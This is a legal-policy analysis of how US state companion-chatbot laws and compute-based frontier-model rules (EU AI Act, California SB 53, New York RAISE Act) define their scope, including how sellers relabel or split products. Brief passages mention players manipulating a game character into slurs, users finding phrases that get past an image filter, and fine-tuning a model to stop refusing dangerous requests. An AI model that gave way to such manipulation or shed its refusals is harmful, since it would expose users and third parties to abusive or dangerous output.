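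Whether New York's law covers a chatbot depends on the chatbot's design. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a relationship by remembering past conversations and preferences to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted "emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three features with "and", so a chatbot with only two of them isn't an AI companion.

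The word "designed" could also be hard to apply, because language models pick up much of their behaviour in training and a developer may not have planned all of it. If a model starts asking users whether they feel lonely, and the company notices but doesn't change it, a court would have to decide whether the company designed the model to ask.

Washington's definition mentions neither design nor social needs. It covers a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) suggests that California goes slightly further because it adds "social needs". That is true only if California's law can cover a chatbot that doesn't sustain relationships. Otherwise, "social needs" is an extra condition, and Washington's law is broader.

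Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), copies Washington's core wording but adds seven exclusions. The core wording tests what a product can do, while some of the exclusions depend on its marketing or primary function.

### Ninety-eight bills and eleven approaches

These four laws came out of a much larger set of proposals. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals. It identified eleven ways of defining the product, five for chatbots in general, three for companion chatbots and three for mental-health chatbots.

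The group sorted the companion chatbot bills by whether they are based on capability, like California's, behaviour, like New York's, or intent, like the proposed federal GUARD Act. The GUARD Act depends on whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship. New York's law doesn't fit its category exactly, because it covers a system only if both its design and its behaviour qualify.

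A bill can also change category as it moves through a legislature. Gluck and Fryc's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) listed Washington's HB 2225 as behaviour-based in February, but Gluck's April comparison lists the enacted law as capability-based. The April label fits the final text, which doesn't mention unprompted questions.

General chatbot bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona covered chatbots open to the public but had long lists of exclusions, including one for embedded features. That exclusion resembles OMB's exception for common commercial products. The chatbot exclusion makes sense for a drafting assistant in a word processor, but read literally, it could also exempt a flirtatious character built into a social media app. Arizona's governor vetoed the state's bill in June, while Hawaii's became law.

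Bills in Utah and Nebraska covered chatbots that met a threshold of one million monthly users, gave human-like responses, and that minors were likely to use. The user threshold exempts small firms and focuses the bills on products that could harm many people. But it doesn't measure how much a chatbot might harm each user, and the bills would not cover a companion app with 50,000 devoted teenage users.

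A few bills on mental-health chatbots used a trigger that none of the companion laws has. A Pennsylvania bill, for example, would apply if a system imitated a therapist and led users to reasonably believe they were receiving treatment, whatever the developer intended.

### "Used only for" customer service or productivity

California excludes a bot that is "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. The word "only" makes this much stricter than a test based on the bot's main function, so an assistant that people use for office work 95% of the time and for companionship the rest isn't excluded. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes most of the state laws as exempting systems "whose primary purpose is not companionship", but California's exclusion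 is narrower than that.

The California Legislature didn't specify whether the operator's or the customers' use of a chatbot determines if it is excluded. If the operator's use counts, a shop's support bot stays excluded even when a customer starts telling it about a divorce. If the customers' use counts, the shop could lose its exclusion because of a few such conversations, without knowing it. The first reading seems more workable, though it gives the operator a reason not to look closely at its chat logs. The Future of Privacy Forum found the same uncertainty in many of the 2026 bills.

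New York's law excludes a customer-service system only if a business uses it "solely" for that purpose. A tool for efficiency, research or technical assistance need only be "primarily designed and marketed" for that purpose. An office assistant can therefore offer casual conversation and remain excluded, as long as the conversation is secondary in both its design and its marketing.

In Washington, a business bot keeps its exclusion if it doesn't sustain a relationship over several conversations "and" produce outputs likely to stir the user's emotions. The "and" probably means a bot has to do both to lose the exclusion, so remembering a customer's shoe size shouldn't be enough. Connecticut instead requires that the operator not market the bot to consumers as a companion. This can only make the exclusion harder to get, since the "used only for" condition also applies.

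Connecticut also excludes any "narrow, task-specific tool", but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that a tool whose primary function is to discuss mental health remains covered even if it is narrow.

### Voice assistants

California, Washington and Connecticut exclude stand-alone speakers with voice assistants from their companion chatbot laws, but only if the device doesn't sustain a relationship or produce outputs likely to affect the user emotionally. An older smart speaker that sets timers and plays songs easily qualifies, but one that runs on a language model and remembers that its owner's mother is ill may not. The exclusion doesn't cover phone assistants, because a phone isn't a stand-alone speaker.

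State laws describe the emotional effect slightly differently. California and Washington use the term "emotional response", which could include laughing at a joke. Connecticut uses "emotional attachment", which is closer to the harm that worried lawmakers.

Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, excludes voice assistants without that condition. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts Oregon's law with Washington's. Oregon's definition resembles New York's, but New York has no exclusion for voice assistants, so they are covered there if they meet the definition.

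### How a game character loses its exclusion

California's exclusion for video games applies only to a bot that is a feature of the game and is limited to replies related to the game. The bot must also be one that "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on topics unrelated to the game. Washington and Connecticut use nearly the same words.

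Irvin and colleagues, who are lawyers at Reed Smith, read "cannot" in Connecticut's version as requiring a studio to build working restrictions into the software, not just adopt a policy against such conversations. Their example is the Darth Vader character that Epic Games added to *Fortnite* in May 2025, which answered players aloud using Google's Gemini model and a synthetic voice from ElevenLabs. Players almost immediately manipulated it into swearing and using racial slurs. The public reports didn't involve self-harm, but the same tricks could presumably get a character to talk about it.

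If "cannot" means that no player can ever get the character to do what the exclusion rules out, hardly any character that runs on a language model qualifies. A court might accept reasonable safeguards instead, but that reading is harder in Washington, where lawmakers wrote "reasonable measures" into several of the law's duties and not into this exclusion.

Irvin and colleagues also worry that a regulator might not accept a character as a "feature" of a game if the character runs on another company's model. That objection seems unlikely to succeed, because products routinely contain parts from other suppliers. Connecticut's law doesn't cover a model supplier to the extent that the supplier doesn't solely determine how the model reaches users, so the duties would normally fall on the game studio.

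The condition on self-harm may discourage studios from letting characters respond helpfully to players in distress. If a player says they want to die and the character responds with sympathy and a crisis line number, the character has arguably discussed self-harm, and the studio could lose the exclusion. The studio would keep it if the character changed the subject back to the game. A studio could avoid the problem by showing a fixed message outside the conversation, which probably doesn't count as the character discussing self-harm.

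A game character that loses the exclusion is covered only if it also meets the law's definition. A shopkeeper character that swears at players but keeps no memory of them the next day might not meet it.

### Three products in two states

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with a memory | Probably covered | Probably not covered, unless it raises emotional subjects unprompted |
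| Shop's support bot that remembers customers | Not covered if used only for customer service | Not covered |
| Game character that remembers the player and talks freely | Probably covered if it can discuss self-harm or unrelated topics | Covered if designed to befriend the player and ask about the player's feelings |

The general assistant helps with spreadsheets and recipes, remembers earlier conversations and will talk about anything. It appears to fall under California's law because it gives human-like responses, can keep somebody company and isn't used only for productivity. Its maker could argue that meeting "social needs" requires more than a friendly tone, but that is hard to maintain once users tell the assistant about their problems every evening and it remembers what they said.

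The maker has better arguments in New York. The assistant has a memory and can sustain a personal dialogue, but it might never ask an emotional question that goes beyond what the user has just raised. The maker might also rely on the exclusion for tools "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or research. Both arguments become weaker if the maker adds a morning message asking how the user is feeling.

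A maker can also easily avoid coverage under New York's three-part test by switching off the assistant's unprompted questions. This changes the product itself, since it removes one of the things that draw people into a relationship with it, but a user who confides in the assistant every evening may hardly notice.

The shop's bot is the easiest of the three to classify. It remembers orders and sizes, and greets returning customers by name. California's exclusion has no condition about memory or relationships, so it applies as long as the shop uses the bot only for customer service. The bot doesn't meet New York's definition because it asks no emotional questions.

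A shop's customer service bot could become covered if the shop tries to make customers fond of it. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty may easily fall into the companion category under Washington's law. A bot that warmly asks about a customer's new baby might also be covered in California, where it is open to question whether that is still only customer service.

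The game character travels with the player through a long fantasy story, remembers what the player did and answers whatever the player says. Irvin and colleagues think such a character arguably meets some states' definitions of a companion chatbot. In California, coverage then depends on whether the studio can keep the character's conversation on the game.

New York has no exclusion for games, so the character's status depends on the definition alone. Designers often intend a character like this to simulate friendship, but it is harder to tell whether the character asks about the user. "Do you miss your village?" is about the player's fictional hero, while "You sound tired tonight, is everything all right at home?" is about the player. A character that asks the second kind of question could count as a companion in New York, even though New York's law is supposed to be narrower than California's.

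### Assistants, tutors and wellness tools

Business groups object that laws defining companion chatbots by what they can do cover too many products. StateScoop reported that TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed SB 243 partly because it considered the bill's definition too broad. A LexBlog post contains a similar criticism of Washington's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum acknowledges that a test of conversational ability may cover general assistants, tutors and wellness apps.

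The wording supports the objection. An AI tutor that remembers a pupil's struggles with fractions and encourages the pupil each week gives adaptive, human-like responses over many conversations. California's law has no exclusion for education. Washington's law excludes a teaching tool only if it is designed solely for a curriculum, is narrowly tailored to it, and doesn't offer "open-ended conversational companionship", so a tutor that will chat about anything after the lesson isn't excluded.

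A wellness app that talks users through a bad night comes even closer to meeting the definition of a companion chatbot. Connecticut excludes some health software, but not if it has anthropomorphic (human-like) features or its developer designed it to meet social or emotional needs. Few conversational wellness apps would qualify for this exclusion.

Whether this breadth is a flaw depends on what the law requires. Under SB 243, an operator must, among other things, publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users and tell people they are talking to software if they might reasonably believe they are talking to a human. These duties are a modest burden and a sensible precaution for the maker of a general assistant, but they are harder to justify for a small tutoring company that could face private lawsuits over a missed notice.

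The duties are also getting heavier. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The law also requires risk assessments and independent audits. It amends the duties in section 22602 and adds a new chapter, but its title lists no change to the definition in section 22601 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If the new duties apply to a maker of maths software, the cost of an audit that a company with millions of teenage users can afford could ruin it.

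The reply to the business groups is that people also become attached to products not marketed as companions. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, a general assistant. A law limited to products marketed as companions would probably not have covered ChatGPT. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported SB 1119. I find the reply persuasive for general assistants, but it doesn't show that tutors or shopping bots cause the same harm.

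### How often people use general assistants for company

By the companies' own counts, companionship is a small part of how people use general assistants. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as having an emotional or personal purpose. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play at 0.4%.

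OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people, more than many dedicated companion apps could attract.

These figures come from 2025 and from companies with an interest in low numbers. The two usage studies are also of little use for learning about children, since Claude's terms required users to be adults and the ChatGPT study excluded users who had given an age under 18. A count of conversations also doesn't show how they develop. Anthropic noticed that long conversations that began as advice or coaching sometimes turned into companionship. This is modest evidence for a capability test, because neither the user's first request nor the company's advertising would have revealed the relationship.

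### New York's second, broader law

New York has since added a second trigger for coverage, the user's age. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots when the user is under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

The law firm Fox Rothschild describes the new law as covering companions that give "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This threshold is much lower than the three-part test in New York's 2025 law. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* had objected to similar wording in an earlier draft, arguing that it would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. A general assistant that falls outside the 2025 law because it never asks emotional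 questions may well be covered by the new law when a teenager uses it.

The banned features include flattery and outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions. On a broad reading, a homework helper that calls a pupil's essay brilliant could break the law. Gluck told LaCasse that it's unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Like California's first law, this one has a broad definition, but it imposes outright bans instead of light duties, so a mistake about scope could do a company much more harm.

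### Lawsuits that avoid the definitions

The largest state action so far doesn't depend on any of these definitions. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). They sued under consumer protection laws, which apply to businesses generally, so a court can decide the case without settling whether ChatGPT is a companion. Kentucky and a number of parents have also sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters and would clearly be covered by most of the definitions anyway.

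Disputes over scope are most likely in California, where an injured user can sue without waiting for an official to act. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the 2025 law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, from the law firm Wiley. Washington's law will also allow private suits from January 2027, and its exclusion for business bots leaves much open to dispute.

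## Rules triggered by what a system can do

Coverage under California's first companion chatbot law depends on whether a chatbot can meet social needs, but the law gives no way to measure that. The EU, California and New York also base their rules for the most powerful AI models on capability, which they measure by the amount of computation used to train the model. These rules don't depend on what the model is for, so they can cover the model behind a word processor's drafting assistant even if customers use the assistant only to correct punctuation.

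### Models with systemic risk

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

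The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider. Some concern the model itself, including its number of parameters, training data, types of input and output, test results and autonomy. Others concern its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model could therefore enter the category partly because of its popularity rather than its capabilities.

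Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

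Only general-purpose models can be in the category. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one thing competently, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or predicting the weather, doesn't count, however much computation it used. By the same reasoning, a model that could only design biological molecules would be outside the category, even if some of the molecules were dangerous.

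### Why training computation stands in for capability

Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data it was trained on. Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, so this one number reflects two of the main causes of capability. Developers can also calculate it before training, because they have to plan a large run and reserve the chips. A capability test requires a finished model, and the tester's choices affect the result.

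Under SB 53, California's law on powerful models, when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training computation is a simple test that developers can apply in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because companies often keep the size of their models and training data secret.

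The European Commission accepts that training computation is "an imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable one for now.

### One model above the line and one below it

For many language models, a developer can estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

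Suppose two companies each train a model with 70 billion parameters. The first uses 25 trillion tokens and the second uses 23 trillion:

- Model A: 6 × 70 billion × 25 trillion = 1.05 × 10^25 operations
- Model B: 6 × 70 billion × 23 trillion = 9.66 × 10^24 operations

The Act presumes that Model A has high-impact capabilities but makes no such presumption about Model B, although a user would probably struggle to tell them apart. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and both models are well within 30% of the threshold, so Model B's provider could make an honest estimate that put its model on the wrong side.

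Model B may not stay below the line either. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, including training after release, as part of the same model's life. Another 0.81 trillion tokens would take Model B over 10^25. The provider must also count the computation it spends generating private synthetic training data, including examples it never trains on. It doesn't have to count computation for safety testing or failed experiments.

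A developer can instead estimate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

### How a provider can rebut the presumption

Model A's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks. It bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model presents such risks. The Commission expects test results or forecasts of them, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools.

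A provider can't contest its model's classification by pointing to safeguards. If a model could help someone make a weapon but its safeguards block such requests, the Commission still considers the risk present and treats the safeguards only as a way of managing it. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the classification ends on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

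Model A's provider has a fairly good case in late 2026. The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Model A exceeds it by 5%, far less than the strongest models do.

This definition has a weakness because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack in 2024 can give the same help in 2026, but it's less likely to be among the most advanced by then. Defences may have improved, which would justify some relaxation, but the definition doesn't take this into account.

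### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A model with 500 billion parameters would need about 33 trillion training tokens to reach it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same threshold. The governor signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced nearly all of the original text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

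| Rule | Training computation | Applies from | Can the provider contest coverage? | Can officials add a model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | January 2026 | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | January 2027 | No | No |

In both states, any developer of a covered model must publish basic information about the model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons assistance or a cyberattack without meaningful human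 oversight. In New York, these large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The revenue condition measures what a firm can afford rather than what its model can do, so a start-up with little revenue and a very capable model would have only the lighter duties. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation. The Department of Technology must make recommendations on the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

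The state laws also cover internal use, requiring large developers to regularly send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The EU's duties apply to a model only if its provider puts it on the EU market, but the European Commission counts some internal uses as putting it on the market, such as using the model to run a process essential to a service for customers.

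### Where the proxy fails

A threshold based on computation misses capable models if developers learn to do more with less. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report gives 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the parameters in use do any arithmetic, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24. (With all 671 billion, the formula would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25.)

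In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1, a model it built on V3, did about as well on reasoning tests as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. The additional training would have had to triple the total compute to reach the EU's threshold. The results suggest that a model could come close to the best with a third of the threshold compute, but they don't prove that R1 had high-impact capabilities, because reasoning tests cover only some of what a model can do.

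Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, causes a similar problem. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train several smaller models, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various tests. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train the original model. That's understandable, since a developer may not know the figure for another company's model, but the smaller model can inherit abilities that took far more computation to create than its own total includes.

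The guidelines may treat a laboratory that distils its own flagship model more strictly than a competitor that distils the same model. They mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they regard a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life. A smaller version from the same company might therefore keep the flagship's classification, while a competitor that trained an identical model on the flagship's answers would start with its own, much lower total of training compute.

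The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. The clause would not have covered cheaper distillation, and the 2026 amendment removed it. California has no equivalent, so neither state now has a rule aimed at distillation.

Computation used to run a model doesn't count towards any of the thresholds. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples, then made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a difference of two questions out of 30, with no change to its parameters. A customer who pays for more reasoning therefore gets a more capable system than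 the training total indicates. New York's original text required developers to consider whether someone could run a model with "increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk, but the amended version doesn't mention this.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that it reflected technology from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but Bertuzzi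 found no commitment to change it.

A higher threshold would exempt providers of ordinary models, but it would also miss more models like R1. The EU can handle this better than the two states because the Commission can raise the threshold and still designate unusually capable models below it. That would depend on the Commission testing models it has no duty to examine, and the note apparently gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

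### When the model is inside a product

Suppose a word-processor company licenses Model A from an AI laboratory and uses it in a drafting assistant. The laboratory keeps all the duties for systemic risk, and the word-processor company has the duties the AI Act attaches to the assistant as an AI system, which may be few. A laboratory that puts its own model into its own office suite has both sets of duties.

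The laboratory must also give the word-processor company documentation about the model, without being asked. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the technical requirements for building it into a product, and information about its training data. A product maker that receives it doesn't have to assess the model's systemic risks itself, which is sensible because it usually can't see how the laboratory trained the model.

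An exception applies to models from outside the EU. If the laboratory clearly forbids anyone to use or distribute its model in the EU, a company that sells a product containing the model there anyway becomes the model's provider. The company would then have to carry out evaluations and risk assessments for a model it didn't build, so a product maker should check the model's licence before selling in the EU.

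A product maker can also become a provider by modifying the model. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For Model A, a third is 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or about 8.3 trillion tokens of further training. A company that tunes the model on a billion tokens of legal documents would use about 0.004% of the original computation. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

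If the company doesn't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Model B is just below the systemic-risk line, so a company that couldn't estimate its training computation would become a provider after using about 79 billion tokens, whereas one that knew the figure could use nearly 8 trillion.

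A product maker that passes the threshold with Model A must notify the Commission and comply with the duties for systemic risk. The threshold can miss important changes, because a company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than a third of the original computation. The Commission could still argue that such a company is a provider, because the threshold is a rule of thumb and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

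The US state laws contain no such fraction. They define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the 10^26 threshold. The better reading is that a product maker that only fine-tunes another company's frontier model isn't covered, because it hasn't used that much computation itself.

### A mixed test for intimate images

In July 2026 the EU added a ban to the AI Act based on a system's purpose, capabilities and safeguards. It covers AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Gao's (2026) article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

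Under Article 5(1a), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a provider breaks the ban in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to produce the material. The second is when the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

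A dedicated app advertised as able to undress people in photographs falls under the first part. The provider can't avoid the rule by renaming the app a "swimwear preview", because the second part would still apply if the app readily produced nude images. A lawful version for adults may be possible, but under recital 12, in the Official Journal of the European Union, the provider is expected to reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox saying "I have permission" probably isn't enough.

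A general image editor has many legitimate purposes, so the second part of the ban matters more. A user might upload a photograph of a colleague, ask the editor to remove her clothes, and get a realistic result. If the same request works repeatedly and the provider has no effective safeguards, the provider is breaking the ban, even if it advertises the editor only for holiday photographs. The ban makes the provider responsible for foreseeable misuse, whereas the Act's rules for high-risk uses exclude such misuse from a system's intended purpose.

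The editor's provider can stay within the law by training the model to refuse, filtering the output, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Under Recital 12, safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If users discover a phrase that gets past the filter, the provider has to respond once it notices the problem or someone reports it. What counts as a sufficient reduction is unclear, and a provider and an authority could easily disagree about an editor that fails once in ten thousand attempts.

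Deployers, by contrast, are liable under the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A photography studio that retouches wedding pictures using an editor with poor safeguards therefore doesn't violate the ban. Editing an existing intimate image doesn't violate it either, as long as the change, such as a brighter background, doesn't expose more of the body or alter the nature of a sexual act.

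Safeguards can take an image editor outside this ban, but they can't take a model out of the systemic-risk category. The difference makes sense because providers can still sell models in that category, with duties that include reducing the risk, while a ban on every system that can make intimate images would remove many ordinary image editors from sale.

### Removing a capability from the model

A developer can also try to reduce a capability itself. Suppose a laboratory removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%.

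The removal would raise the share of the test that the model fails from 10% to 20%. But the model could still be much better at hacking than the laboratory's previous one, because general skill at programming and reasoning probably carries over to attacks. Leaving out the most obviously dangerous material might therefore limit a capability without removing it.

The change wouldn't affect whether the model met any of the computation thresholds, since training on slightly different data takes about the same number of operations. It could affect coverage under a rule based on the hacking test, depending on the threshold lawmakers chose. The model would no longer be covered at a threshold of 85%, but it still would be at 75%. In the EU, the laboratory could mention the removal to help rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities, because the Commission advises providers to describe how they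 selected their data. One weaker skill probably wouldn't be enough to rebut the presumption if the model was otherwise among the most advanced.

Removing the material has an advantage over a filter, which leaves the knowledge in the model. This matters most if the laboratory publishes the model's parameters, because anyone with suitable hardware could then run it without the filters. However, someone with a collection of cyberattack material could also train the published model further to try to put back what the laboratory left out.

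## Relabelling, bundling and splitting products

Sellers can often take a product out of a rule's scope more cheaply by renaming it, placing it inside a larger product or dividing it into parts than by changing the product itself. A laboratory changes the product when, for example, it leaves hacking material out of a model's training data. Whether a seller relabels, bundles or splits a product depends largely on money.

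### When leaving a rule pays

Suppose a seller knows that a rule covers its product. C is the compliance cost it would avoid by leaving the rule's scope, r is the cost of making the change, m is the value of the sales it would lose, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the penalty. Leaving pays if:

C > r + m + pF

In this invented example, a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Complying with the rule would cost 400,000. Renaming the tool a "document organiser" and rewriting the brochure would cost 20,000, and the company would lose 50,000 from buyers who wanted a ranker. The penalty is 3 million.

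- At p = 5%, relabelling costs 20,000 + 50,000 + 150,000 = 220,000, so it pays.
- At p = 15%, it costs 20,000 + 50,000 + 450,000 = 520,000, so it doesn't.

The company breaks even if its chance of being caught is 11%. If a regulator would also order it to comply, getting caught would mean paying the 400,000 on top of the penalty, and the break-even chance falls to just under 10%.

F has to be the amount the seller would actually pay, which can be far below the headline figure. Under the EU AI Act's cap for small firms, a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most 3% of that, or €60,000. With the other figures unchanged and in euros, relabelling would cost it no more than €130,000 even if it were certain to get caught, so its only reason not to try would be the order to comply. A seller with no money is even harder to deter. CFO Dive reported that a US settlement with the start-up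 Air AI included an $18 million judgment, but its operators would pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest.

The lost sales, m, can also be negative. If customers prefer an assistant that comes with their office suite, bundling increases sales, and the vendor would do it even without a rule.

### The cheapest move against each trigger

| Trigger | Cheapest move | Does the risk change? |
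|---|---|---|
| Main function | Add non-AI features, or sell the AI inside a suite | No |
| Intended purpose | Rewrite the brochure, instructions and terms | Only if customers change what they do |
| Decision role | Have a person approve each output | Hardly, if the person approves nearly everything |
| Capability | Stay just under the threshold | Slightly, if the threshold measures the right thing |

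Adding a calendar and a page-layout tool to a report-writing program makes AI a smaller share of the product, but the program still writes the same reports. Although the additions take real programming work, they don't change the risk.

Rewriting a product's documents costs less and can have slightly more effect on how it is used. If the applicant ranker's new instructions tell employers not to rank people with it, some will obey, but the rest will keep ranking people because that is why they bought it.

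Usually the employer, rather than the seller, changes the product's role in the decision by adding a human reviewer. A reviewer who has four seconds for each application may be recorded as the decision-maker but seldom changes the outcome. A reviewer with enough time, the full file and permission to disagree does reduce the risk, but their wages may well cost more than complying would.

Under a capability test, the seller has to change the product itself, but perhaps only a little. A laboratory planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, about 6% earlier, and stay outside California's SB 53. The model would be almost as capable, and the laboratory could make up the difference by letting it reason for longer, since that computation doesn't count toward the law's threshold.

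### Sellers that overstate their AI

US agencies have brought a series of cases over false AI labels, but in the best-known ones the seller overstated its use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices fraud on investors, charged the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions with making false statements about their use of AI (Fortune, 2024). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's survey of such cases, reports that Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company accused of inventing results for its AI fraud detector, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and was sentenced to a year and a day.

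Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases "without human intervention". Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that its true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger had raised more than $40 million. He has pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial rather than settle.

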